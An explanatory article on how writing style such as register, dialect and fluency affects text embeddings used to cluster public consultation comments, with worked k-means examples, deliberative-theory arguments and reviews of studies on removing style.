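# Removing Writing Style from Text Embeddings Before Clustering Opinions

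## How comments become clusters, and how writing style can split people who agree

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a computer model assigns to a piece of text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Organisations that run public consultations can use embeddings to sort written comments into clusters, then report the clusters as the public's views. But embeddings also reflect style, which here means aspects of wording, such as formality, dialect and fluency, that could change without changing the comment's claim. Two people who want the same thing can therefore end up in different clusters because one writes formally and the other casually. Researchers have proposed several ways of removing style from embeddings, but most of their experiments address related problems, such as differences in document source or language, or dialect in classification tasks, and few test opinion clustering.

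Automation is appealing because consultations can produce so much text. France's Grand Débat National, a nationwide consultation in 2019, produced about 355,000 free-text answers, which Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) set out to prepare for clustering in *The GDN-CC Dataset*. In Britain, demand for Consult, a government tool that analyses consultation responses, exceeds capacity, so officials can join a waitlist before a rollout across government due in 2027, according to the government's guidance page *Consult* (2026). Consult sorts responses into themes that officials have already edited, whereas pure clustering uses no prewritten list of themes and groups comments by the distances between their embeddings.

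### What an embedding records

An embedding model turns a text into a fixed number of coordinates, typically several hundred or more. No single coordinate has to mean anything. The useful information lies in where a text sits relative to other texts, and the usual measure of that is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their directions count. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Many models output vectors of length 1, in which case the squared straight-line distance between two texts equals 2 − 2cos(u, v), so ranking pairs by angle or by distance gives the same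 order. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of public comment analysis, merged argument labels into one concern when their average cosine similarity was at least 0.6, so that "Reduced food access" and "Reduces food access" would count once.

Models acquire this geometry through contrastive training. Developers start from a language model that has learned to fill in missing words and then, as Fan, Sachan and colleagues describe in *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), refine it on hundreds of millions of text pairs. Each pair holds two texts that belong together, for instance a question and its answer. For a text q with partner p, training lowers the quantity

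−log [ exp(cos(q, p)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, d)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over the partner and a batch of unrelated texts d, and τ is a constant that sets how heavily near misses count. The quantity approaches zero only when q lies much closer to its partner than to anything else in the batch. Developers often add "hard negatives", texts that look like good matches and are not.

That formula has no term for meaning, so training strengthens whatever helps the model pick out the partner. This includes register (the level of formality a writer adopts for an occasion) if partners tend to share it. Another cause, according to Fan and colleagues, is that developers often fill a training batch from a single source so that the model has to tell texts apart by content. The model then gets little practice comparing texts across sources, and different sources can drift into separate regions of the space.

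Embeddings capture stance, the side a comment takes on the question, fairly weakly. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, instructed three embedding models to find arguments for or against given claims. Before any extra training, 39.7% of the best model's results on held-out arguments were on the right topic but the wrong side. This is not very surprising, since "the bus lane is a good idea" and "the bus lane is a bad idea" share a subject and nearly all their words. Clustering algorithms respond to relative distances, so when the stance signal is weaker, smaller differences in style can obscure it.

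### From a pile of comments to a list of themes

The Autonomy Institute's *Scribe* (2024), a set of slides about the non-profit's in-house tool for survey answers, describes a typical pipeline. A language model splits each long answer into single points. An embedding model converts each point into a vector, a clustering algorithm groups the vectors, and a language model summarizes each group. The official who commissioned the survey may read only the summaries.

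Many pipelines also reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions before clustering. Communalytic, a tool for analysing social media posts, goes from 512 or 1,024 dimensions to three, according to Social Media Lab's *Introducing the New Topic Analyzer in Communalytic*. It uses UMAP, an algorithm that keeps neighbouring points close together but preserves larger distances less accurately. There is no reason to expect this step to filter out style. If a comment's nearest neighbours in the full embedding are there because they share its register, UMAP will tend to keep them close.

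K-means is the simplest of the common clustering algorithms. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres among the comments, often at random. It assigns each comment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its comments, and repeats the two steps until no comment changes cluster. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between comments and their centres, which is the error that k-means minimises, so the procedure always halts. It can halt at a poor grouping, so analysts run it from several starting positions and keep the run with the smallest error. HDBSCAN, which Lequeu and colleagues used on the French comments, instead looks for dense regions and leaves stray points out of every cluster. The common algorithms all take the distances between comments as given.

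Those distances only roughly match the judgement of people who know the subject. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) had six experts arrange Danish policy statements on a canvas, 20 at a time, with similar statements close together. They then checked whether 32 embedding models put the same statements near each other. The best models fell 18 percentage points short of the agreement between experts on statements about welfare, and 27 points short on statements about responsible AI. Models that matched the experts poorly also tended to produce poorer clusters (a rank correlation of 0.86, although both scores derive from the same canvases). In its clearest errors, the best model grouped statements by shared vocabulary and general topic. For example, experts placed a complaint about central regulation near a complaint about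 slow revision of the Budget Law, because both concern the same constraint on municipalities, but the model put it nearer to a statement about social inequality. The study did not vary style while holding the claim fixed, so it does not show how much of the gap is due to style.

### Grouping people by votes instead

Polis, an open-source platform used by Taiwan's government and others, avoids the problem by grouping participants by their votes rather than their wording. Participants submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on the statements of others. The paper *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation. The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. The program fills each gap with that statement's average vote and drops anyone who has voted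 fewer than seven times. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the rows differ most, reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, and k-means groups the participants on that map. The program tries two to five groups and picks the number that best separates them. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, describes the same sequence of projection and k-means.

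Polis places participants by their votes and ignores the text of their statements, so two people who vote alike end up close together even if one writes in dialect and the other writes like a planning lawyer. Wording may still affect how other people vote on a statement. Polis's developers judged language processing too unreliable for short texts when they built it, and as of 2023 it still used none, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023).

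Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, reports that a Dutch civic association gave up Polis after one trial because its organisers could find no substantive connection between the statements Polis presented as consensus. A more relevant limitation here is that Polis needs votes, and a consultation that collects letters or web forms has none. Other methods place opinions by their text, and the related-work survey in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) lists Polis beside them. The two approaches can also be combined. The notebook *Polis 2.0 Pipeline* embeds the statements in a Polis conversation and clusters them, so writing style can affect the map of statements, but not where people are placed.

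### Four comments on a bus lane

K-means can group comments by style instead of opinion even when it works correctly. Suppose four residents comment on a proposed bus lane, and each comment's embedding has only two coordinates. One is stance, where positive values mean support, and the other is style, where positive values mean formal writing.

| Comment | Stance | Style |
|---|---|---|
| "The lane would shorten journeys and merits approval." | 1 | 2 |
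| "yes pls, bus takes forever, just build it" | 1 | −2 |
| "The lane would remove parking and should not proceed." | −1 | 2 |
| "no way, where are we meant to park" | −1 | −2 |

Each side has one formal and one informal writer, so style doesn't predict stance. With k = 2, clusters that follow style have centres at (0, 2) and (0, −2). Every comment is then a distance of 1 from its centre, and the total squared error is 4. Clusters that follow stance have centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so every comment is a distance of 2 from its centre and the error is 4 × 2² = 16. Of the seven ways to divide four comments into two groups, grouping by style has the smallest error. Grouping by stance comes sixth, behind even the four groupings that separate one comment from the other three, which each have an error of about 13.3.

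Cosine similarity gives the same result. The two supporters have a similarity of −0.6, while the two formal writers, who disagree about the lane, have a similarity of 0.6.

k-means could still arrive at the stance grouping by luck. If the centres happen to start at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each comment is already with its nearest centre and the program stops. But the usual precaution of running it several times and keeping the smallest error will discard that result as soon as one run finds the style grouping.

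Deleting the second coordinate leaves the comments at 1, 1, −1 and −1. Grouping them by stance now gives an error of 0, while grouping by style still gives 4, so k-means groups the residents by their opinion of the bus lane.

With stance at ±a and style at ±b, the squared distances to the cluster centers add up to 4a² when comments are grouped by style and 4b² when they are grouped by stance. The clusters therefore follow whichever coordinate has the larger spread, whether or not it is relevant to the question. The numbers in the table are invented, and real embeddings have no axis labeled "style". Deleting style left stance intact only because the two were unrelated in this example; if supporters mostly wrote formally, the deletion would remove some of the stance too. Real data can still behave similarly. When Fan and colleagues clustered congressional bill summaries together with senators'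 tweets, they found clusters dominated by one source.

### What reaches the reader of the report

The error depends on how many clusters the analyst asks for. With two clusters, each holds one supporter and one opponent of the bus lane, so the clusters don't show the disagreement the council wanted to hear about. With four, support for the lane appears as two separate themes. Splitting a theme this way can change the order of priorities. Suppose 300 of 1,000 respondents want later buses and the clusters divide them evenly by register. The report then lists two themes of 150 each, and a rival demand with 200 backers ranks first.

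Summaries can make the problem worse, because a language model will write a fluent paragraph about any cluster it receives. If the members of a cluster share only a writing style, the summary may say that respondents "express frustration" or "offer detailed considerations", and the council learns nothing about their views on the lane. One summary in the Autonomy Institute's slides covers more elections, community events, racial equality, reduced immigration and housing affordability in a single group. The slides don't explain why those comments were grouped, and style may not be the reason, but the example shows how easily a summary can hide the lack of a shared claim.

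The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Lequeu and colleagues cite research that links clarity of writing to socioeconomic status, so a pipeline that sorts by fluency could partly sort by class. Rystrøm and colleagues found that embeddings matched expert judgement slightly less well for some groups of authors than for others, by gender in one dataset and by political party in the other. The differences were small but persisted after controls for statement length and shared vocabulary.

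One way to reduce the effect of style is to rewrite the comments before embedding them. *Urania* (2025) describes a pipeline for chatbot conversations in which a language model first summarises each conversation, so that conversations with similar content but different structure get closer embeddings. Lequeu and colleagues had language models restate each French argument in a common style and fill in any missing context. The average silhouette score, which measures how tight and well separated clusters are, rose from 0.46 to 0.59. But restating texts in a common style makes them more alike anyway, so tighter clusters are weak evidence that people who agree have been grouped together. A better test kept the clusters from the restated texts but showed a language-model judge only the original wording. In 90% of comparisons, the judge found pairs from these clusters more coherent than pairs from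 clusters of the original texts. However, it was judging thematic coherence, not agreement, and the restatement had added context as well as removing style, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing style alone.

Rewriting a comment can also change its substance, meaning what it claims, the side it takes and the reasons it gives. Lequeu and colleagues examined 100 restatements that annotators thought needed correcting and found that 72% of the errors were analysis or conclusions the citizen had not written. Further training of a smaller model cut such additions sharply, to 2 in 100 restatements. The researchers still warn that standardising a comment can discard its sentiment and nuance.

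Three other kinds of remedy leave the comments as written and change the embeddings. Linear projection estimates the directions in embedding space along which texts differ by style and removes each embedding's component along them, much as the example deleted its second coordinate. Adversarial training uses a classifier that learns to predict style from the embeddings, and adjusts the embedding model until the classifier does badly. Contrastive fine-tuning on rewrites continues the model's original kind of training with pairs of texts that make the same claim in different styles, so that their embeddings move closer together.

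## Where writing style ends and opinion begins

Removing style from an embedding requires deciding what counts as style. Formality is an easy case, since a resident can support a bus lane as clearly in slang as in official prose. Anger is harder, because an angry comment may differ from a calm one only in wording, or it may show that the writer cares more.

### The parts of style and substance

Register, dialect and fluency are all parts of style, but they vary for different reasons. The same resident may use a casual register with a neighbour and a formal one with the council. A dialect is a group's shared variety of a language, with its own regular grammar and vocabulary, and its speakers can use it formally or casually. Fluency is a writer's control over the language, which shows in spelling, grammar and sentence structure. Readers often mistake dialect for a lack of fluency. "The buses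 be late" follows a rule of African American English, while "the buses is usual late" is more likely a slip by someone who is still learning English or typing in a hurry.

Two residents who support the lane share a stance, but their comments differ in substance if one wants faster journeys and the other wants cleaner air. Stance also differs from sentiment, the positive or negative feeling a text expresses, because a cheerful comment can oppose the lane.

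Take the comment "The buses are usually late, so build the lane" and change one thing at a time:

| What changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Register | "Buses habitually run late; the council should therefore build the lane." |
| Dialect | "The buses be late, so build the lane." |
| Fluency | "The buses is usual late so build lane." |
| Reason | "The buses are usually full, so build the lane." |
| Stance | "The buses are usually late, but don't build the lane." |

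The amount of rewording is a poor guide to whether the substance of an opinion has changed. A change of register can reword most of a sentence without changing the claim, while replacing a single word can change the reason given for it.

### The matched-pair test

To classify a less obvious feature, an analyst can rewrite the comment without it and ask whether the writer would accept the new version as saying the same thing. If so, the feature is style, and the two versions form a matched pair, meaning two texts with the same substance but different style. The feature counts as substance only if no rewrite without it would satisfy the writer, since a single failed attempt may just be a bad rewrite.

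The writer has to judge whether a rewrite keeps the meaning, because other readers can miss a change. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) told a language model to rewrite news headlines in a new style while strictly preserving their content. One headline was "Whoopi Goldberg tells racist fantasy fans to 'get a job'". In the model's version, Goldberg urges "fans of racist fantasy" to seek employment opportunities. The word "racist" now describes the fantasy rather than the fans, and the taunt reads as sincere advice. Organizers of a consultation can rarely ask thousands of respondents to check rewrites, so in practice someone else has to guess what each writer would accept, preferably someone who speaks the same dialect.

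### Hard cases

African American English uses an unconjugated "be" for things that happen regularly. "The buses be late" means that they are usually late, whereas "the buses late", with no verb, normally means that they are late now. Linguists call this a difference in aspect. Rewriting the first sentence as "the buses are late" loses it, and the council can no longer tell whether the complaint is about regular delays or a current one. "The buses are usually late" keeps the meaning. Removing style can therefore change the verb form, as long as it preserves the regularity that is part of the opinion.

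Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 35 matched pairs of texts in standard American English and African American English and treated each pair as identical in propositional content. Some of the differences involved habitual "be", which marks an event as regular, so those pairs match in content only if the standard version also conveys that regularity. A method that learns from pairs where the standard version leaves it out would learn to discard aspect as if it were style.

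A hedge can be part of the writer's style or part of their opinion. Someone who writes "I just feel the lane is maybe a good idea" may only be polite, and if so would accept "the lane is a good idea" as a paraphrase, but someone who writes "I'd support it if the disabled bays stayed" would not accept "I support it". The "might" in "the lane might help" could express doubt or politeness, and only the writer knows which.

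Anger is partly style, because a writer can often drop the swearing without changing the demand. But intensity also shows how much an issue matters to someone, and a council choosing between repairs needs to know that. The political theorist Iris Marion Young objected that norms of deliberation falsely equate objectivity with calm, according to *Deliberation as dispassionate and disembodied*, an Evergreen State College course page on her work. Software can also mistake dialect for anger. Törnberg had 19 language models judge whether short messages expressed anger, and all 19 labelled the African American English versions as angry more often, by 15 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant for nine models. These were direct judgements by chatbots, not embeddings, but an analyst who used such labels to preserve anger while removing dialect would be starting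 with labels that already mix the two.

Sarcasm passes the test, but removing it is risky. Someone who wrote "Oh brilliant, another bus lane" would probably accept "I don't want another bus lane" as a rewrite, so the sarcasm is style. But the rewrite works only because the rewriter recognized the sarcasm and reversed the literal meaning. A method that only removes the sarcastic tone from an embedding could leave something close to praise for the lane.

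A technical term is usually a matter of style when it has an everyday equivalent. A transport planner who writes "modal shift" would accept "people switching from cars to buses". Other terms make a distinction that a casual paraphrase loses. A bus gate closes a short stretch of road to most other traffic, while a bus lane takes up only part of the road, so a rewrite that replaces one term with the other changes the proposal.

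A personal story can itself be the reason for an opinion. Suppose a resident writes, "My mother missed dialysis twice because the 14 never came." The rewrite "unreliable buses harm patients" keeps the general point but drops the evidence for it, and the resident could fairly object. Evergreen State College's *Elements of communicative democracy* reports that Young wanted storytelling, greeting and rhetoric to supplement argument in democratic discussion because they help people who share few assumptions communicate.

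Whether the story has to stay depends on what the clusters are for. If the council only wants to count demands, the dialysis comment belongs with every other request for reliable buses. If it wants to know why people are asking, the comment belongs with others about medical appointments. Intensity likewise matters more for setting priorities than for counting supporters. Wibisono and Wang define content as whatever must stay fixed in a given application, and style as whatever may change. They note that research on style embeddings usually treats sentiment as style, but that it can equally be content, since turning a positive text negative may change the information it conveys. In a consultation about a bus lane, sentiment will often make up most of a respondent's answer.

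### The argument for removing style

The case for removing style before clustering rests on four premises:

1. Style and substance are separable.
2. Embeddings carry enough style to change which comments end up together.
3. Some method can remove the style and leave the substance.
4. Clusters should represent claims, not the people who make them.

All four claims have to hold. For example, if embeddings contain little information about style, removing it risks damage for no benefit. Experiments on particular models can measure how much style the embeddings carry and how cleanly a method removes it. Whether style can be separated from opinion is partly a question about language, and what clusters should represent is a political question.

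### Training a model to separate content from style

The hard cases suggest that style and substance can usually be separated, given a purpose and a careful rewrite. Wibisono and Wang tried to teach a model this distinction from examples. They wanted to find out which changeable features of a text affect an outcome, such as how the wording of a course description affects enrolment, so they needed to vary the style while keeping the content the same.

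Their method splits each embedding into two shorter lists of numbers, a content part C and a style part S. Write h(c, s) for the embedding of a text with content c and style s. Training lowers the averages of

‖C(h(c, s)) − C(h(c, s′))‖²

and

‖S(h(c, s)) − S(h(c′, s))‖²

where c′ is another content and s′ another style. The first quantity is zero when texts with the same content get the same content part, however their authors wrote them. The second is zero when texts with the same style get the same style part, whatever they are about. A model could reach zero on both by giving every text the same numbers, so a third term penalises it if a decoder cannot rebuild the original embedding from the two parts.

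Wibisono and Wang prove that the separation is perfect if all three terms reach zero. The proof assumes that each embedding comes from only one combination of content and style, and that content and style are statistically independent. Public comments may well violate the second assumption, for instance if homeowners write more formally than tenants and also want different things. In the paper's extreme example, every positive review is about food and every negative one is about drink, which would make separating content from style difficult, if not impossible.

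The method worked on very simple texts, one-line reviews such as "This pumpkin is fabulous and glorious", where the content was the food or drink and the style was the pair of adjectives. Classifiers could tell whether a review was about food or drink with 100% accuracy from the content part but only 52% from the style part, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They could tell whether the wording was positive or negative with 53% accuracy from the content part and 100% from the style part. Two existing style embeddings retained much more content, and classifiers identified food or drink from them with 97% and 96% accuracy. Subtracting those embeddings from a comment's embedding could therefore remove some of its topic too.

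The experiment succeeded, but the "style" it removed was whether the reviewer liked the product. Removing the same thing from consultation responses would remove the respondents' opinions.

The method did not work well on 20,000 real news headlines. For each one, a language model wrote a version with the same content in a different style, and another with the same style but about universities. The prompt for the second version included an instruction to preserve the "grammatical skeleton", and the style part mostly learned that. When Wibisono and Wang combined the content of one headline with the style of another, the results were often garbled. For example, "Court rules NY Democrats gerrymandered district boundaries", in the style of a headline about cash aid in Togo, became "NYC: Democratic Policy Delivers to Neighborhoods in New York City", which omits the court and replaces the accusation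 with promotion.

A third experiment, on restaurant reviews that a language model had generated, treated sentiment as content. The researchers rewrote each of ten reviews in 100 styles and scored the results from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). The average score had the expected sign for nine of the ten reviews. The exception was a complaint about over-salted chicken, which averaged +0.53. Individual rewrites could also reverse the sentiment. One turned a review calling a restaurant's pad thai awful into "Panda's Palace had incredible Pad Thai which is ridiculously flavorful". Averages hide this kind of error, which could cause a respondent's objection to be grouped with supporting opinions.

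None of these texts were consultation comments. The main result probably reflects the narrow training pairs more than any limit on what a model can separate, since the prompt practically defined style as grammar. But a council would face the same problem, because it would have to use examples to show the model what style is, and the model would learn whatever those examples had in common.

### Should clusters represent claims or speakers?

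A council asks about a bus lane to find out what residents think of it, so the political premise seems obvious at first. Deliberative theory, the study of how citizens reason together about public decisions, adds a point about fairness.

In *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, Fraser (1990) examines the ideal of public debate in which people set aside rank and talk as equals. Drawing on historians' work, Fraser argues that debates held in the name of this ideal had rules of style and decorum that were themselves signs of status, and that these rules informally marginalised women and working people. In republican France, for example, an austere way of speaking passed for "rational" and "manly", and its promoters dismissed the speech of the salons, where women had more influence, as "artificial" and "effeminate". Attention to inequalities within deliberation has since become established in the field,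 according to *The Long Life of Nancy Fraser's "Rethinking the Public Sphere"*.

Young made a similar argument about meetings that are formally open to everyone. Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, explains that Young distinguished external exclusion, where people are left out of a discussion, from internal exclusion, where they take part but what they say carries less weight because of unstated expectations about proper speech. Such norms favour formal speech with a rigid logical structure, according to Evergreen State College's *Norms of deliberation as culturally specific*. Young also denied that dispassionate speech is neutral. People often use it to make self-interested claims look impartial. For example, a resident worried about a parking space might write about "the character of the area".

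Fraser and Young were writing about people who talk to each other, but extending their arguments to clustering software seems fair. If a consultation accepts everyone's comments but scatters the informal ones across vague clusters, the residents who wrote them have taken part without much effect. Chambers credits Young with the advice not to judge an argument by how someone phrases it, which is close to a case for ignoring style.

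But the same theorists also give reasons to hesitate. Fraser argues that taking part means speaking in one's own voice, not just stating propositions in some neutral form. Since no public forum is culturally neutral, passing everyone's speech through a single filter favours the group whose norms the filter follows. Rewriting every comment in standard English would be a fairly literal example. Fraser adds that pretending inequalities don't exist usually helps the dominant group, and that discussing them openly is mostly better. Young's *Social Difference as a Political Resource* similarly argues that people in different social positions know different things about how a society works, and that a democracy should draw on that knowledge.

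Much of this is compatible with grouping comments by their claims. When a resident writes that the last bus leaves before her cleaning shift ends, her social position is part of what she is saying, and the matched-pair test would protect it. Young also points out that members of the same social group usually disagree about politics, so a cluster of people who share a dialect would misrepresent many of them. A council that removes style from the embeddings can still quote comments in their original wording in its report, and say which neighbourhoods or age groups raised each point if it has asked for that information.

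In some cases, a group's vocabulary is part of its claim. Fraser's example is the feminist movement of the late twentieth century, which invented terms such as "sexual harassment" and "the double shift" to describe experiences that had no name. Someone translating those terms into the official language of the time might have written "unwelcome behaviour" or "housework", and lost the complaint. Quoting the original comment in the report would help only if the comment had already been placed in the right cluster.

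## How strongly embeddings register style, and how to measure it

The case for removing style assumes that embeddings carry enough of it to change which comments are grouped together. Experiments have tested whether a classifier can identify a writer's style from an embedding, how far a change of style moves the embedding, and whether the change puts the comment in a different cluster. Only a change of cluster directly affects what a council reads, and a comment can stay in the same cluster even if a classifier can identify its style or a change of style moves its embedding.

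### Why detectable style may not affect clusters

To find out whether embeddings reveal style, an analyst trains a probe, a classifier that predicts an attribute such as dialect from finished embeddings. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, and it can give a very large weight to a coordinate that barely varies. If formal comments always score 0.51 on some coordinate and informal ones always score 0.49, the probe can separate them perfectly. K-means weights all coordinates equally when it adds up squared differences, so this coordinate contributes only 0.0004 to the squared distance between a formal and an informal comment.

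A larger invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose half the comments on a bus lane support it and half are formal, with no link between stance and style. The average squared distance from a comment to the centre of the whole collection is 0.2, and comments follow a normal distribution within each group.

| Feature | Gap between group averages | Standard deviation within a group | Probe AUC | Cut in k-means error from splitting by this feature |
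|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.9998 | 1.25% |
| Stance | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 11.25% |

AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen formal comment higher than a randomly chosen informal one (or a supporter higher than an opponent). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a gap g and standard deviation σ, AUC equals Φ(g/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column depends only on the gap, because splitting a collection into equal halves with averages g apart lowers the mean squared error by (g/2)². The probe therefore detects style much more reliably than stance, but splitting by stance lowers the k-means error nine times as much as splitting by style.

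Knowing how far a rewrite moves a comment doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose comment x is closest to centre c₁, and the next centre is c₂. The boundary between the two clusters runs halfway between the centres, at a distance from x of

m = (‖x − c₂‖² − ‖x − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖)

With the centres fixed, the comment crosses that boundary only if it moves more than m in the direction of c₂. A small shift in that direction can therefore change the cluster of a comment that is already near the boundary, but even a large shift parallel to the boundary has no effect on which cluster a comment is in. If every respondent wrote in the same dialect, and the dialect shifted every embedding by the same distance in the same direction, the distances between comments would stay the same.

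### How far dialect moves an embedding

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) measured how dialect affects EmbeddingGemma, an open embedding model from Google, using two collections of matched pairs. ParallelAAVE pairs tweets in African American English with human rewrites in Standard American English. Multi-VALUE applies grammatical rules to standard sentences to produce versions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English.

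The tweets and their rewrites had an average cosine similarity of 0.92. For comparison, Yang also damaged or translated the standard versions:

| Change to the standard text | Similarity to the standard text |
|---|---|
| Random replacement of 5% of characters | 0.956 |
| Random insertion of characters, at a 5% rate | 0.951 |
| African American English | 0.92 |
| Random deletion of 15% of characters | 0.840 |
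| Translation into one of six languages | 0.534 to 0.872 |
| Random or alternating capital letters | 0.702 to 0.786 |
| Replacement with an unrelated text | 0.41 |

In Multi-VALUE, all five dialects had similarities above 0.98, higher than those of any damaged or translated text. The gap between the collections probably reflects how much of the text changes. Someone rewriting a tweet can replace slang, spelling and whole phrases, whereas Multi-VALUE's rules alter particular points of grammar. Tests that rely on rule-based dialect could therefore understate how much real writers' dialect shifts embeddings.

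Yang concluded, reasonably given these figures, that the model represents the pairs as equivalent in meaning. But high similarity doesn't prevent a classifier from telling the dialects apart. In another experiment, Yang trained probes on the internal states of nine language models as they answered reasoning problems written in both dialects. The probes identified the dialect with 99.0% to 100% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. These were not embedding models and the texts were not tweets, so the result doesn't establish that dialect is equally easy to detect in EmbeddingGemma's embeddings. Those embeddings probably contain some information about dialect, though, since classifiers can recover a document's source from its embedding almost perfectly.

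Similarity is an unreliable guide to practical consequences, as results on the same reasoning problems show. Of the changes that preserved meaning, the switch to African American English left the models' internal states closest to the originals, yet it lowered accuracy the most, by 3.09 percentage points. Translations and random character noise lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. By contrast, *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026), a study of training for dialect robustness, found that with one training method, models whose representations of standard and dialect text became more similar also improved more on their tasks (a correlation of 0.81). Whether similarity predicts performance seems to depend on the model and the task, so a consultation team has to check the clusters directly.

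### The right yardstick for a single consultation

Comments on the same bus lane share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so their similarities to each other should be well above the 0.41 for unrelated texts. That makes a similarity of 0.92 less reassuring than it looks next to 0.41. Yang didn't measure similarity within a topic, so we can only guess how far above 0.41 these comments would be.

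Dialect strongly affects the distances between embeddings. With embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 0.16 for the dialect pairs and 1.18 for unrelated texts, so the dialect gap is about 14% as large. If two different complaints about the lane have a similarity of 0.90, their squared distance is 0.20, and the dialect gap is 80% as large. At a similarity of 0.95, the squared distance falls to 0.10, and changing a comment's dialect would move its embedding further than replacing the comment with a different complaint.

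Two studies give some reason to expect such small distances between different claims. Sparacino and colleagues found that embeddings often retrieve arguments on the right topic but the wrong side. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, found that changing one fact moved an embedding much less than a faithful rewrite did, although the rewrites were about five times as long.

On the other hand, not all of the 0.08 shortfall from perfect similarity need pull dialect speakers together. For matched pair i, the difference between the two embeddings can be written as δ + rᵢ, where δ is the average difference over all pairs and rᵢ is what remains for that pair. The average squared distance then splits into two parts:

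average ‖δ + rᵢ‖² = ‖δ‖² + average ‖rᵢ‖²

Yang's averages are compatible with the 0.16 coming entirely from δ or entirely from the remainders. In the first case, comments in the two dialects would form parallel clouds 0.4 apart, which k-means might well separate. In the second, each rewrite would move in its own direction, which could still split people who agree but wouldn't group dialect speakers in their own cluster.

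### Style against topic in French literature

*Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of style and topic, using literary texts. It uses Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style*, which tells one story about bus passengers in many styles, and Félix Fénéon's very short news items, which cover many topics in one ironic style. GPT-4o then rewrote each set in the manner of the other, which gave four groups of 73 texts in French and the same in English.

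| | One style | Many styles |
|---|---|---|
| One topic | GPT-4o's versions of the bus story in Fénéon's style | Queneau's originals |
| Many topics | Fénéon's originals | GPT-4o's versions of the news items in Queneau's styles |

They embedded the texts with twelve models, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, and measured the average distance from each text to the centre of its group. Fénéon's originals, which cover many topics, were more spread out than Queneau's originals, which use many styles, for nine of the twelve models in French and eleven in English. Topic therefore had the larger effect in most models. Giving the news items a variety of styles also spread them out further, in every model and both languages. The bus story gave less consistent results. For six models in English, the versions in a single style were significantly more spread out than Queneau's originals,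 the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Icard and colleagues also ran k-means with four clusters and compared the results with the four groups. Their score averages purity, the share of texts that belong to the majority group in their cluster, with normalised mutual information, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much a text's cluster reveals about its group. Clusters that separated the bus story from the news items perfectly but ignored style would score about 0.5. With the full embeddings, most models scored higher, up to 0.67 for mistral-embed in French and 0.75 for voyage-2 in English. The lowest French score was 0.41, for all-MiniLM-L12-v2. Many of the clusters therefore probably reflected something besides topic, though that could have included GPT-4o's own habits as well as the styles it was imitating.

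A follow-up, *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), used 96 versions of another bus story, by Stéphane Tufféry, and 288 excerpts from novels by Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. Three language models rewrote each bus text in the style of each novelist, producing 864 imitations. The researchers then tested whether k-means could recover the three collections from the embeddings of thirteen models. Reported purity ranged from 0.57 for all-MiniLM-L12-v2 to 0.77 for xlm-roberta-large, with multilingual-e5-large and mistral-embed both at 0.68.

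These purity scores are hard to interpret. Under the standard definition, purity can't fall below the share of texts in the largest group, which here is 864 of 1,248, or 0.69. Twelve of the thirteen scores are lower, so they must come from a different calculation or an error. The three collections also differ in topic and in whether a person or a model wrote them, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the embeddings had separated them by style.

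The study's other analysis related the spread of the embeddings to measurable features such as sentence length and vocabulary. The correlations were at most 0.21 for the human authors and 0.18 for the imitations, which kept the topic of the bus story. A correlation of 0.21 explains about 4% of the variation. In four of the six comparisons, the strongest feature was the density of named people, places and organisations. In a consultation, many of these names are part of the substance, such as the street a respondent is complaining about.

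The two French studies are little reassurance to someone analysing a consultation, even though topic usually outweighed style. Responses to a consultation on one bus lane share a topic, so they are more like the table row where the topic stays the same. The analyst needs stance and reasons to outweigh style, and neither study varied stance or reasons.

### Formality and spelling errors

Changes of register measurably affect performance on ordinary embedding tasks. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) had a language model rewrite formal texts informally and informal texts formally. This was one of eight kinds of change they tested on 19 English datasets, and all eight significantly lowered the embedding models' average scores. Paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and changes of style together lowered the scores of three of the smaller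 models by an average of 3.7 to 4.4 points. Larger models scored better overall but lost about as much from the full set of changes.

Poor rewrites don't seem to be the main cause. Human raters scored the rewrites 3.95 out of 5 on average for making the style change and preserving meaning, and embeddings moved substantially even when raters considered a rewrite faithful. The benchmark includes clustering of research papers and newsgroup posts, but its average also covers seven other kinds of task. For clustering, the benchmark rewrites every text in the collection, so a uniformly formal collection becomes uniformly informal. This is a different problem from clustering a consultation that contains both formal and informal comments.

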